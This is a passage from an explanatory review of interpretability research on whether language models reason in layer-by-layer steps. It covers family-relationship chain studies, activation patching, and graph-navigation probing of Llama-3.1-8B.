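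This evidence is stronger against the idea that networks advance one hop per layer than against composition in general. A network that doubles its search radius with each layer needs only one extra layer to go from two hops to four. The score also averages over all the tokens of an answer, many of which may need little reasoning.

Curth and colleagues designed their family stories to avoid this averaging. Each story states between two and ten relationships and ends just before the one-word answer, such as "grandson". In most of the smaller models, correct answers began to appear in the logit lens at about the same layer for every story length. In the largest models, including Llama 3.1 8B, they appeared several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones.

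They also traced where information travels. They changed one relationship in a story, then restored the original state at one token and layer and measured how far the original answer recovered:

recovery = max(0, (d_restored − d_changed) / (d_original − d_changed))

In longer stories, information about a relationship usually began to spread to other tokens at an earlier layer. It also reached the last token earlier when most of the relationships were between siblings, but not when they were more varied. The models therefore seem to use somewhat more depth on longer chains of relationships, partly by starting sooner, but they don't use a fixed number of layers per relationship.

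Training on the task made the pattern clearer. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, updating either all the weights or only a small set of additions to the attention weights. When they updated all the weights, correct answers appeared in later layers for longer stories, and the models used the last relationship in the story first and the first one last. When they updated only the additions, the models answered at a similar depth regardless of story length.

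Surprisingly, the models with the more step-like pattern did worse on stories of 11 to 15 relationships, while the restricted models had no trouble. Curth and colleagues suggest that the more step-like models had learned to use all their layers on the training lengths, leaving none for longer chains. The test may also have overstated the restricted models' ability. The family trees cover only three generations, so longer stories contain more siblings, who usually don't change the answer.

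The order in which a model combines family relationships is weak evidence about whether it works in steps. A son's sister's son is a grandson whether we first combine "son's sister" into "daughter" or "sister's son" into "nephew". A network can therefore start at either end or combine pairs in the middle, as it can with running products. A chain of stored facts must be followed in order, because a model cannot look up Lennon's spouse until it has identified Lennon.

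### Graph navigation in Llama

*How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of search in an ordinary language model. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B a graph-navigation problem that normally requires several steps of search, and compared its internal processing with classic algorithms. They extracted possible sequences of nodes from successive layers and found support for neither breadth-first nor depth-first search.

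Two other changes were more gradual. Attention shifted towards the correct path as the model processed the prompt, and the internal representations of the goal and a competing node moved apart across the layers. Eberle and colleagues think the model gradually shifts towards a preferred choice, and they conclude that it does not seem to rely on an accurate map of the graph or search it step by step.

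*Position* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025), a longer paper on the same project, lists some alternatives to classic search. One is *amortized inference*, in which a model compresses a procedure it has used often into a direct mapping from problems to answers. Such a model could rank D above X at node C without representing E, F, G and H in turn.

Of the findings on language models, this one is the strongest evidence against a search account, but only for the algorithms and the model that the team tested. A network that worked backward from the goal would not visit the nodes in either of the two orders. A network that merged partial paths wouldn't either, because it would extend several parts of the route at once. Breadth-first search also allows D and X to appear in either order.

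The shift in attention along the prompt is another problem for a schedule based on layers. If the model updates its preference each time it reads another part of the graph, some of its progress happens from one token position to the next, and comparing layers at a single position would miss it. One possible test is to replace a node's state with its state from a graph where that node leads elsewhere. Only a search spread over the prompt should follow the new edge, so the test could distinguish such a search from a gradual preference.
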